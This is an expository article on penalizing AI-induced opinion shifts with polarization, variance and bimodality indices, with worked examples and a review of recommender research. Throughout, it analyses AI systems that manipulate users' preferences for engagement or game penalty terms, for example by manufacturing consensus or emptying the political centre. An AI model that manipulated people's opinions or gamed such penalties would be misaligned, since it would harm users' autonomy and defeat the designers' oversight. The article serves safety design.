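# Polarization, Dispersion and Diversity Indices as Penalties on AI-Induced Opinion Shifts

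## Opinion distributions and the idea of penalizing a shift

An opinion distribution is the share of a population at each position on an opinion scale. If 20 percent of adults strongly disagree with a policy, 40 percent disagree, and so on up a five-point scale to "strongly agree", those five percentages are the distribution. An index is a rule that turns an opinion distribution, or a pair of them, into one number. Social scientists use indices to describe divided electorates, and economists and ecologists use some of the same formulas to measure market concentration and the variety of species.

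The indices matter to AI safety because they have been proposed as a way to penalize AI systems for shifting people's opinions. A system with millions of users can change the opinion distribution of a whole country even if nobody asked it to. The proposal is to measure this change with an index and subtract the result, as a penalty, from the objective that the system learns to maximize. Whether the penalty helps depends heavily on the index, because the system will learn to lower the chosen index in whatever way is easiest.

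### Side-effect penalties

The idea of penalizing a shift comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favor the actions that earn more of it. Designers can usually specify a reward for the task, but it is much harder to list everything the agent should leave alone, and anything they omit has no effect on the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of such difficulties, treats side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, which are harms to people outside the task.

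Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the remedy with two household examples. An agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both do something irreversible, but only the vase is avoidable. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too, so they subtract a penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

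$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The designers compare $s_{t+1}$ with a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$. The function $d$ measures how much the two states differ, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the shortcut through the vase gains 1 point, the omelette is worth 40, and each breakage carries a penalty of 5 after weighting by $\beta$. The agent correctly walks around the vase and makes the omelette. If $\beta$ were ten times larger, the penalty would be 50 and the agent would not make the omelette. If $\beta$ were ten times smaller, the penalty would be 0.5 and the agent would break the vase to take the shortcut.

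The baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as the weight. Krakovna and colleagues show that the obvious choice, the state of the world when the agent started, can give the agent a reason to interfere with events it didn't cause. In their example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Comparing instead with what would have happened had the agent done nothing removes that incentive, but it can also lead the agent to undo its own work. An agent that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, and they include a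 forecast of that action's delayed effects.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the design of any such penalty into the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight. They also stress that some impact is neutral or good, which is a particular problem for opinion penalties. A chatbot that talks people out of a false rumour changes the opinion distribution, and a penalty on change penalizes this exactly as it would penalize spreading the rumour.

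### Opinions as a side effect

One reason to penalize an AI for changing people's beliefs and preferences, as one might for breaking a vase, is that the usual objectives don't account for such changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a recommender could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well, provided the person stayed engaged. They tested a penalty of this kind on simulated users.

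An objective that doesn't penalize changing people may reward it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a toy example. Bob dislikes conspiracy content, and the first time the system uses it to influence him, he gives a rating of −100. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates the next round +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximizes the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him and keep him converted.

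Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the rule also keeps him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They compared eight objectives and found that each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing. A penalty on the opinion distribution avoids having to choose between Bob's earlier and later preferences. However, it depends only on where opinions end up, not on whether people are glad that theirs changed.

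This matters mainly because AI systems are capable persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

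When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is consistent with an earlier and larger experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which had 76,977 participants and tested 19 models, found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. A penalty therefore depends heavily on the survey date, since an index computed on the day of the conversation would use a shift almost seven times as large as the one that lasted. But when someone talks to a chatbot every week, the effect does not have ten months to fade between conversations.

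These experiments probably overstate what an ordinary assistant does in one conversation, since the researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to take part. There is less evidence about systems in normal use. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) puts the number of participants at nearly 5,000 over seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. People who had followed conservative activist accounts under the algorithm kept following them without it. The experiment tested a feed rather than a chatbot, and it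 detected no effect on partisanship. It still matters for choosing a baseline, because turning a system off does not necessarily bring back the opinions that people held before it.

Opinions also spread from one person to another, so an AI system can affect people who never use it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a network where 60 percent of users adopt an AI with a slant on abortion. The long-run average opinion in these simulations always shifts towards the slant, and the shift is largest when the population is almost evenly balanced and the AI favours the smaller side.

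Nearly all of these results are averages, which don't show how the shift was spread across a population. A mean shift of 12.9 points could mean that everyone moved 12.9 points, or that a quarter of people moved about 52 points and the rest didn't move. These outcomes are very different politically, and telling them apart requires the whole distribution.

### Positions, shares and types of scale

The positions on a scale are numbered $1, \dots, n$, and the shares of the population at those positions are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. The running example is the five-point agree–disagree (Likert) scale: strongly disagree, disagree, neutral, agree, strongly agree. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of models of how opinions spread, lists many alternatives, including yes or no, the 0-to-10 scale of the European Social Survey, and continuous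 scales on which a person can be anywhere between two ends.

The type of scale determines which calculations on the answers are meaningful. The usual classification goes back to S. S. Stevens in 1946. On a nominal scale, the positions are only labels, such as the names of political parties. One can count supporters and compare shares, but no party lies "between" two others. An ordinal scale adds an order. "Strongly agree" lies beyond "agree", so one can also count the people at neutral or below, or find the median answer. An interval scale adds known distances, as on a thermometer, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Averages and gaps between people have a definite meaning only when these distances are known.

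The five-point scale is ordinal, so the answers do not show whether the step from neutral to "agree" is as long as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Researchers commonly code the positions as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and treat the steps as equal, which turns the ordinal scale into an interval one. This is often harmless. But as Starnini and colleagues note, the resulting average is usually not an answer that anybody could have ticked, and every index built on distances depends on the assumption that the steps are equal.

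### Spread, polarization, diversity and distance

Starnini and colleagues use two populations to show that there is no unique answer to which is closer to consensus. Both are measured on a three-point scale of no, neutral and yes. In the first, 85 percent say no and 15 percent say yes. In the second, 10 percent say no, 80 percent are neutral and 10 percent say yes. The first has the larger majority, while the second has less disagreement overall. The candidate penalties differ in much the same way, because they measure different properties.

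Spread, or dispersion, is how far apart the positions of two randomly drawn people tend to be. Measuring it requires distances between positions, so on a five-point scale it needs the equal-steps assumption or some substitute for it.

A population is polarized, in the sense most political scientists now use, when it has gathered into a few large groups that agree internally and stand far from each other. Bipolarization is the case of two such groups near opposite ends of the scale. Opinions can also be spread out without forming such groups, for instance when every position has the same support. Psychologists use "group polarization" differently, to mean that the members of a discussion group all become more extreme in the same direction, which can leave them in complete agreement.

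Diversity depends on how many positions have supporters and how evenly the supporters are divided among them. It doesn't depend on the order of the positions or the distance between them, so a population split equally between "disagree" and "strongly disagree" is as diverse as one split equally between the two ends of the scale, though hardly anyone would call the two situations equally tense. For the same reason, diversity can be measured on nominal scales, where spread has no meaning.

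Distance from a baseline measures how much two distributions differ, such as those before and after deployment. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Of the four, it is closest to the $d$ in the side-effect formula and has the same weakness. A population that becomes less polarized can be as far from its baseline as one that becomes more polarized.

### Six example distributions

Six invented distributions illustrate the differences. Each shows, in round percentages, how the public answers one policy question on the five-point scale. "Start" is the public before an AI system goes into use, and the other five are possible states of the same public afterwards.

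| Name | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Before deployment |
| mirror | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | The majority changed sides |
| rearranged | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | The same shares moved to other positions |
| agreement | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Everyone met in the middle |
| split | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Everyone went to the ends |
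| even | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | All positions became equally common |

In the "start" row, 60 percent of people oppose the policy, 20 percent support it, and the most common answer is a mild "disagree". The "mirror" row reverses this distribution, so 60 percent now support the policy and 20 percent oppose it. The public is exactly as divided as before, but a referendum would now go the other way. This is the outcome to worry about if the fear is that an AI system might decide a political question.

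"Rearranged" has the same five shares as "start" (40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 percent), but they are attached to different answers. Strong disagreement and total support for the policy have both doubled to 40 percent, and fewer people give mild or neutral answers. Opponents still outnumber supporters, by 50 percent to 40.

In "agreement", everyone is neutral. Whether that is a success is debatable, since people may have reconciled their differences or stopped thinking about the matter, and the row is the same in both cases. In "split", half the population is at each end. Starnini and colleagues report that most researchers consider any consensus to be the minimum of polarization on a bounded scale, and two equal camps at the ends to be the maximum. There is no accepted ranking of the shapes in between.

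"Even" is one of those. Each answer has a fifth of the population, so 40 percent oppose the policy, 40 percent support it, and there is no longer a majority against it. Someone who values a variety of views could call this the healthiest public in the table, but someone more concerned with common ground could point out that the share of strong supporters has doubled and that no answer is held by more than a fifth of people.

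## Turning an index into a penalty

An AI system's objective can penalize the value of an index, a rise in it, or any change in it. It can also penalize the distance between two distributions, without scoring either one separately. The choice among these forms matters about as much as the choice of index. With most polarization indices, three of the four forms below would let an AI system turn every majority in a country into a minority without any added penalty.

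### Four forms of penalty

Let $p$ be the distribution that the system brings about, $b$ the baseline, $I$ an index and $D$ a distance between two distributions. As in the side-effect formula, $\beta$ is the weight. The system's objective is its task reward minus one of these:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{level:} &\quad \beta\, I(p)\\
\text{increase:} &\quad \beta\, \max\{0,\; I(p)-I(b)\}\\
\text{absolute change:} &\quad \beta\, |I(p)-I(b)|\\
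\text{distance:} &\quad \beta\, D(p,b)
\end{aligned}
$$

A simple index and a simple distance are enough to compare them. The index here is the average gap between two people picked at random, counted in steps on the five-point scale:

$$I(p)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\,p_j\,|i-j|$$

It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer. In "split" it is 2, because two random people are equally likely to be zero or four steps apart. The distance is the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other, which equals $\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-b_i|$. With "start" as the baseline and $\beta=1$, the system pays the following amounts:

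| Distribution | Level | Increase | Absolute change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mirror | 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| rearranged | 1.78 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| agreement | 0 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| split | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| even | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Under the level penalty, "agreement" ties with every other consensus for the best score. A public that unanimously and strongly disagrees also scores 0, and so does one that unanimously believes something false, because the index depends only on the gaps between people. If persuasion takes effort, an optimizer will favour the consensus that takes the least effort to reach. In "start", 40 percent of people already answer "disagree", so making that answer unanimous requires converting the other 60 percent, while making everyone neutral would require converting 80 percent. The penalty therefore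 rewards converting everyone to the most common view, even if that view is mistaken.

The level penalty also differs from the side-effect penalties in that it penalizes doing nothing. A system that leaves "start" unchanged still gets a penalty of 1.30, which gives it an incentive to persuade people on subjects they never raised. Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't remove this incentive. With a fixed baseline, $I(b)$ is a constant, and subtracting the same constant from every option doesn't change which one has the lowest penalty.

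The increase penalty removes the incentive to manufacture a consensus, because it is zero whenever the index falls. But it also doesn't penalize a system that creates a consensus while pursuing its task, which is a realistic worry. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can satisfy some preferences more easily than others, for instance because more content exists for them, so a system may benefit from making its users more alike.

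The increase penalty also lets a shift that lowers the index offset one that raises it. Suppose the system moves all the opponents in "start" to a mild "disagree" and turns the mild supporters into strong ones, which gives (0, 60, 20, 0, 20). The share of strong supporters has doubled, but the penalty is zero because the average gap has fallen from 1.30 to 1.12.

Penalizing absolute change produces the oddest ranking in the table. The penalty is 1.30 for "agreement" and only 0.70 for "split", because "start" is nearer to the top of the index than to the bottom. The system would therefore incur a smaller penalty by dividing the public into two hostile camps than by reconciling it. The penalty may also give the system an incentive to counteract changes caused by outside events. If a national emergency brings people together, the system can reduce its penalty by restoring their old divisions,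 much like the agent that takes the sushi off the conveyor belt.

None of these three penalties distinguishes "mirror" from "start", because the index is symmetric, meaning that its value stays the same when the scale is reversed. This is natural for a measure of how divided people are, but someone who fears an AI system deciding referendums needs a different measure, such as the average answer. The average, with answers coded from −2 to 2, changes from −0.5 in "start" to 0.5 in "mirror".

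The distance penalty also registers it, but has the weakness that the false rumour illustrated. A chatbot that turns "start" into "mirror" receives a penalty of 0.40 whether it used accurate facts or invented statistics. The penalty also grows with the number of people who change their minds, so it discourages correction most where an error is most widespread.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

Every form except the level penalty needs a baseline. A fixed baseline is a distribution measured once, for example just before deployment. A rolling baseline is updated at intervals, so the system is always compared with a recent distribution, such as last year's.

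A fixed baseline goes out of date because opinions change as generations replace one another and circumstances change. After twenty years, a system could lower its penalty by talking people back into the views of the year it was deployed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that a system which strongly aligns its users to their historical preferences becomes steadily more misaligned as their surroundings change.

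A rolling baseline avoids this, but it comes to include the system's own influence. Suppose the system turns "start" into "mirror" in its first year. Under the distance penalty, a fixed baseline gives a penalty of 0.40 every year until opinion returns to "start", while an annual rolling baseline gives it only once. After that, staying at "mirror" incurs no penalty and returning to "start" would incur another 0.40, so the rolling baseline protects old manipulation as well as legitimate change.

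Slow manipulation can also escape the penalty. If the designers ignore annual shifts of up to 0.05 to avoid penalizing noise, the system can move opinions from "start" to "mirror" in eight years without any penalty. Even without this allowance, some distances, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, can penalize many small steps far less in total than one large step.

A rolling baseline can also turn a penalty on change back into a penalty on level. If the system pays for rises in the index and earns a refund for falls, the payments over $T$ periods add up to

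$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[I(p_t)-I(p_{t-1})\big]=I(p_T)-I(p_0)$$

All the intermediate terms cancel. Since the system can't change $p_0$, it is again rewarded for reaching any consensus by the end. Penalizing increases in the index without rewarding decreases avoids this, but then a temporary increase in disagreement is penalized as much as a lasting one of the same size.

In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) study interventions against problems that include opinion polarization. They argue for a soft term in an objective that covers a whole period, rather than a hard constraint at every step. A correction at a single moment may fail because the feedback between users and recommendations continues and can bring the problem back. For opinion penalties, this suggests tolerating temporary increases in polarization and judging a system over a longer period,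 such as an election cycle, instead of after each conversation.

In principle, the best baseline is the distribution of opinions people would have held at the same date without the system. It reflects opinion changes from other causes but not those the system caused. Nobody can observe this distribution, so any penalty has to use a substitute.

### A worked case with simulated users

In their 2022 recommender study, for example, Carroll and colleagues penalized departures from two "safe shifts", preference changes they were fairly willing to trust, rather than trying to define harmful changes. The first was no change from the user's initial preferences. The second was the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations, which they called natural preference shifts and treated as an approximation to having no recommender.

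They represented a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and the item the user chose as a vector $x_t$. Engagement is the product $x_t^{\top}u_t$, which is high when the two point in the same direction. The distance from a safe shift is then

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The measure is how engaging the user's chosen items are now, minus how engaging they would have been under the safe preferences. If a recommender has turned a cooking enthusiast into a gambler, poker videos might score 0.9 under the new preferences and 0.2 under the old ones, a difference of 0.7.

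Unlike the statistical distance in the table above, this distance can be 0 for two very different sets of preferences if the chosen items are equally engaging under both. It is negative if the items suit the safe preferences better. It applies to one person at a time, not to a population.

The penalty simplifies neatly. Write $r_{\text{now}}$, $r_{\text{initial}}$ and $r_{\text{random}}$ for the engagement of the chosen items under the current preferences, the initial ones, and those that random recommendations would have produced. Subtracting both distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, gives

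$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,r_{\text{now}}+\nu_1\, r_{\text{initial}}+\nu_2\, r_{\text{random}}$$

If both weights are one third, the three terms count equally, as they did in the experiments. The recommender is then optimized to satisfy three versions of the same person at once.

The simulation arranged user preferences and content on a circle, in 36 bins of 10 degrees. Users' initial preferences clustered around 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage, especially near 270. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy, and they expected future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one. With random recommendations, they mostly drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drove them to preferences near 270 degrees,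 far from where they started.

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders in two ways. In "oracle training", the recommender interacted directly with the simulated users. In "training in simulation", it interacted with a model fitted to records of earlier choices, as a real company might have to do. The results below all use the simulated users' true preferences.

| Training | Penalty | Current engagement | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences | Sum |
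|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Oracle | Yes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| In simulation | No | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| In simulation | Yes | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without the penalty, the recommender changed its users so much that its content would have had almost no appeal to them at the start, whereas with the penalty they would have found it engaging even then. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from adding the penalty as slight, but it was about 30 percent under oracle training, which a company that depends on advertising might not consider slight.

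The sum consists of the three terms that the penalized recommender was trained to maximize, and the whole increase comes from the two that the penalty added. The increase therefore shows that the penalty can be optimized, but it is weak evidence that users are better off. More independent support comes from the plots of final preferences, which show that preferences stayed closer to both safe shifts under the penalized recommender.

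A company would also have to estimate the scores, because it can't observe anyone's true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the scores with the fitted model, the unpenalized recommender trained in simulation got 7.17, more than double its true score of 3.36. The estimate for the penalized recommender was close, at 15.15 against a true score of 15.52. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly understated the size of the problem, which matters when a penalty has to be weighed against engagement.

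They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that their simulation leaves out the beliefs about the world that also shape real people's preferences. They also warn that blindly minimizing the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that actively keeps preferences static. They included the random-feed baseline partly to guard against this.

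### Objections and alternatives since 2022

Judging a system by a person's baseline preferences doesn't necessarily stop it from changing them. The 2024 paper on changing reward functions by Carroll and colleagues illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The 2022 objective gives some protection against this because it also counts current engagement, but how much depends on the weights.

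Forbidding all influence is more reliable but much less useful. One of the eight objectives in the same paper requires that a person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, which makes inaction the best policy in most of the examples. Another permits influence only if every set of preferences the person could come to hold rates the result at least as highly as inaction. This often rules out all influence too, because the preferences a person would hold with and without the influence rarely agree.

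Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to this conservatism. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose several limits on it instead of a single penalty. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back at the end, not wish things had gone differently. This would permit much of the learning that a distance penalty discourages. But the person looking back has preferences that the system helped to form, and Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist, would endorse his conversion. Endorsement is therefore not enough on its own, and Kanwal and Tran combine it with a limit on manipulation. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that leaves the measures largely unspecified.

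*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives reason for caution about training against simulated people, which has become more tempting now that language models can play them. The study compared how people changed their beliefs after reading comments from a Reddit debate forum with the changes that language models predicted. The models predicted changes more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were smaller. This is a problem for an opinion penalty, which depends on how a shift is spread across people as well as on its average. Without each participant's initial beliefs, the models failed to predict the final ones at all. In a simulation of several rounds, errors also carry over from each round to the next.

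Users can sometimes limit the shift themselves. In the model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions run from −1 to 1. Someone who begins at $x_0$ and always clicks on recommendations at $u_0$ ends up at $\eta x_0+(1-\eta)u_0$, where $\eta$ depends on how strongly the person holds on to the original opinion. With $\eta=0.4$, a firm opponent at −1 who is fed content at +1 becomes a mild supporter at 0.2. If this opponent gradually uses the platform less, their opinion returns to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) bases this return on the psychological idea that temporary changes wear off. Gauthier's experiment on X suggests that they don't always, since switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effect. This remedy also requires people to notice that their opinions are moving and want to stop it.

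### Penalizing what the system shows

A designer can avoid measuring opinions by penalizing the content that the system selects. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2023) starts with the obvious rule that the mix of content shown to each user must stay within a fixed distance of the average mix, and proves that this rule works badly for minorities. Suppose 60 percent of users want only left-leaning news, 40 percent want only right-leaning news, and no category's share of a user's feed may differ from its average share by more than 30 percentage points. The platform then maximizes engagement by showing the majority only left-leaning news and filling half of the minority's feed with it.

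Their alternative sets a minimum. Each user must see every category at least $\gamma$ times as often as the average user does. With $\gamma=0.5$, the majority in this example gets 20 percent right-leaning news and the minority 30 percent left-leaning news, which divides the burden far more evenly. If nobody wants a category, nobody has to see it. In the softer version, the platform may break the rule but pays

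$$\eta\sum_i\sum_j \max\{\gamma\,\bar\pi(j)-\pi_i(j),\;0\}$$

where $\pi_i(j)$ is the probability of showing category $j$ to user $i$, $\bar\pi(j)$ is the average over all users, and $\eta$ is now the weight of the penalty. Like the increase penalty, it charges for deviations in one direction only.

Borgs and colleagues calculated the best policies for 58 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. When they divided people into romance and thriller fans, recommendations became identical for everyone only at $\gamma=0.9$. For horror and thriller fans, whose tastes are closer, this happened at about 0.6. The penalty reduced users' enjoyment only slightly, even with all 18 genres included. At $\gamma=1$, which penalizes any personalization, the platform's best policy was still to personalize and accept the penalty until the penalty's weight, $\eta$, reached about 0.2.

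The practical advantage of such a rule is that an auditor can check it from records of what users saw. One version of the penalty, designed for this kind of audit, is computed at the end of a period from the items shown. It requires no survey, no model of anyone's preferences and no guess about what people would otherwise have thought.

The tradeoff is that the rule does not directly control opinions. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that it treats a hate group's material like that of any other minority, so once some users see it, everyone else must see a little too. They also cite a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. A platform could therefore give everyone a balanced feed, incur no penalty, and still move its users from "start" towards "split".

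## Variance and bimodality

Variance measures how widely opinions spread around their average, and most researchers who model opinions use it to measure polarization. If a balanced feed moved its users from "start" to "split", the variance of their opinions would rise from 1.45 to 4, the highest value possible on a five-point scale. Other researchers prefer a measure of bimodality, which is supposed to be high when opinions form two peaks. Both kinds of index are high for "split", but they often give conflicting results for less extreme distributions, and an AI system can lower one by raising the other.

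### Variance and mean absolute deviation

With the answers numbered 1 to 5, the mean answer is $\mu=\sum_i p_i\, i$. The two usual measures of spread around it are

$$
\text{variance: } \sigma^2=\sum_i p_i\,(i-\mu)^2
\qquad
\text{mean absolute deviation: } \sum_i p_i\,|i-\mu|
$$

In "start" the mean is 2.5. The 10 percent who strongly agree are 2.5 steps above it, a squared distance of 6.25, so they contribute 0.625 to the variance of 1.45. They therefore account for 43 percent of the variance but only a quarter of the mean absolute deviation.

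Variance also equals half the average squared gap between the opinions of two people picked at random, so it is closely related to the average gap used earlier to compare forms of penalty.

| Distribution | Mean | Mean absolute deviation | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis | Sarle's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 2.60 | 0.57 |
| mirror | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.45 | −0.69 | 2.60 | 0.57 |
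| rearranged | 2.7 | 1.50 | 2.61 | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| agreement | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| split | 3.0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| even | 3.0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.70 | 0.59 |

Political scientists have used such measures to judge whether Americans have grown further apart. Lee and Sobel review this work in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024). DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson used variance and kurtosis in 1996 and found no polarization except on abortion. Hill and Tausanovitch estimated people's positions from 67 policy questions in surveys between 1956 and 2012 and found that the variance did not increase. Studies like these can miss a real change if the index they use can't detect it.

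### Kurtosis and Sarle's coefficient

Measures of bimodality use higher powers of the distance from the mean. Skewness uses the third power and is positive when the longer tail is on the high side. Kurtosis uses the fourth:

$$
\gamma=\frac{\sum_i p_i (i-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3}
\qquad
\kappa=\frac{\sum_i p_i (i-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}
$$

Kurtosis reaches its minimum of 1 when everybody is equally far from the mean, which on an opinion scale means two camps of equal size. Kurtosis is high when most people are close to the mean and a few are far away, so DiMaggio and colleagues took low kurtosis as a sign of two peaks. Mouw and Sobel objected in 2001 that kurtosis doesn't measure bimodality. Two camps of unequal size can have high kurtosis. If 90 percent of people are at one end of the scale and 10 percent at the other, kurtosis is 8.1, far above the 3 of a normal bell curve, even though everybody is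 in one of two camps.

Sarle's bimodality coefficient corrects for unequal camps by bringing in skewness:

$$\beta=\frac{\gamma^2+1}{\kappa}$$

Kurtosis can never be smaller than $\gamma^2+1$, and the two are equal only when the whole population is at two positions. The coefficient therefore can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 for any two camps, whatever their sizes. (In this section $\beta$ is the coefficient, not the weight of a penalty.)

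Researchers usually compare the coefficient with 5/9 (about 0.56), its value for a continuous uniform distribution, which has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 9/5. They take higher values as a sign of two peaks, but "Start" scores 0.57 with a single peak at "disagree". Its long tail towards agreement raises the score, which would be 0.38 without the skewness term.

The benchmark is also part of the problem. On a scale with five answers, the uniform distribution is "even", which scores 0.59, and "start" scores below that. A similar mismatch affects spread. Starnini and colleagues suggest dividing the standard deviation, the square root of variance, by its highest possible value and comparing the result with 0.577, the value for a continuous uniform distribution. "Start" scores 0.60 and would count as polarized, but "even" scores higher, at 0.71. Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How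 to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, use a third benchmark, 1/3, the bimodality coefficient of a normal distribution. If a penalty applied only above a threshold, the designer's choice among these benchmarks would determine whether it covered "start".

Hartigan's dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, checks for multiple peaks more directly. It finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the data and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. A skewed distribution with one peak passes, so the test avoids the mistake that Sarle's coefficient makes with "start". But it assumes continuous data. On a five-point scale every answer is a spike, so with a large enough sample the test will reject a single peak even for "start". The result also doesn't depend on whether the peaks are one step apart or four.

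### Tight camps and distant camps

Variance has trouble with how tightly each camp holds together. For two camps of equal size whose averages are a distance $d$ apart,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{d^2}{4}+\text{average variance within the camps}$$

Anything that makes the camps more uniform reduces the second term. Suppose half the public is neutral and a quarter is at each end, or (25, 0, 50, 0, 25). If the extremists on each side become milder and the neutral people divide equally between "disagree" and "agree", the result is (0, 50, 0, 50, 0). The averages of the lower and upper halves are still 2 and 4, but the variance has fallen from 2 to 1. An AI system penalized on the level of variance would therefore gain by emptying the political centre in this way.

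Variance does not measure whether a country is dividing into two blocs, which is what worries some people. One could still reasonably call this public less polarized because nobody holds an extreme view any more, but that is a judgment about moderation, which is different from the absence of camps.

Sarle's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1 in this example, as a measure of camps should, but it doesn't depend on how far apart the camps are. It is 1 when half the population is at 1 and half at 3, and also when half is at 1 and half at 5, although the variance is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. It is also 1 for a nearly unanimous public in which 99 percent strongly disagree and 1 percent merely disagree.

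The coefficient therefore behaves badly near a consensus. At unanimity it is undefined (0 divided by 0), and if one person in a million then moves a single step, it takes its highest possible value. A designer using it in a penalty would at least have to switch it off whenever the variance was small.

### Lee and Sobel's axioms and index

Lee and Sobel begin by listing the properties that a measure of bipolarization should have. They compare each distribution with a fully separated version of itself, in which everyone below some chosen centre has moved to the bottom of the scale and everyone above it to the top. The closer a distribution is to its separated version, the more polarized it is. Put informally, their five axioms are:

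1. Populations with the same opinion distribution get the same score.
2. Moving the whole scale up or down doesn't change the score, and stretching the scale multiplies the score by the same factor.
3. If people on one side of the centre move further towards their own end, polarization does not fall.
4. If people on one side of the centre move closer together without changing their average, polarization does not fall.
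5. The score is a true distance between two distributions, so it is zero only when they are identical.

Variance violates the fourth axiom, as the emptied centre shows. Sarle's coefficient violates the third, since moving a whole camp further away doesn't raise it. The version that Lee and Sobel examine also violates the first, because it corrects for sample size. With the skewness and kurtosis of "start", it gives 0.53 for a survey of 50 people and 0.57 for one of 5,000, on opposite sides of the 5/9 benchmark. Lee and Sobel rightly treat this effect as unimportant in large samples.

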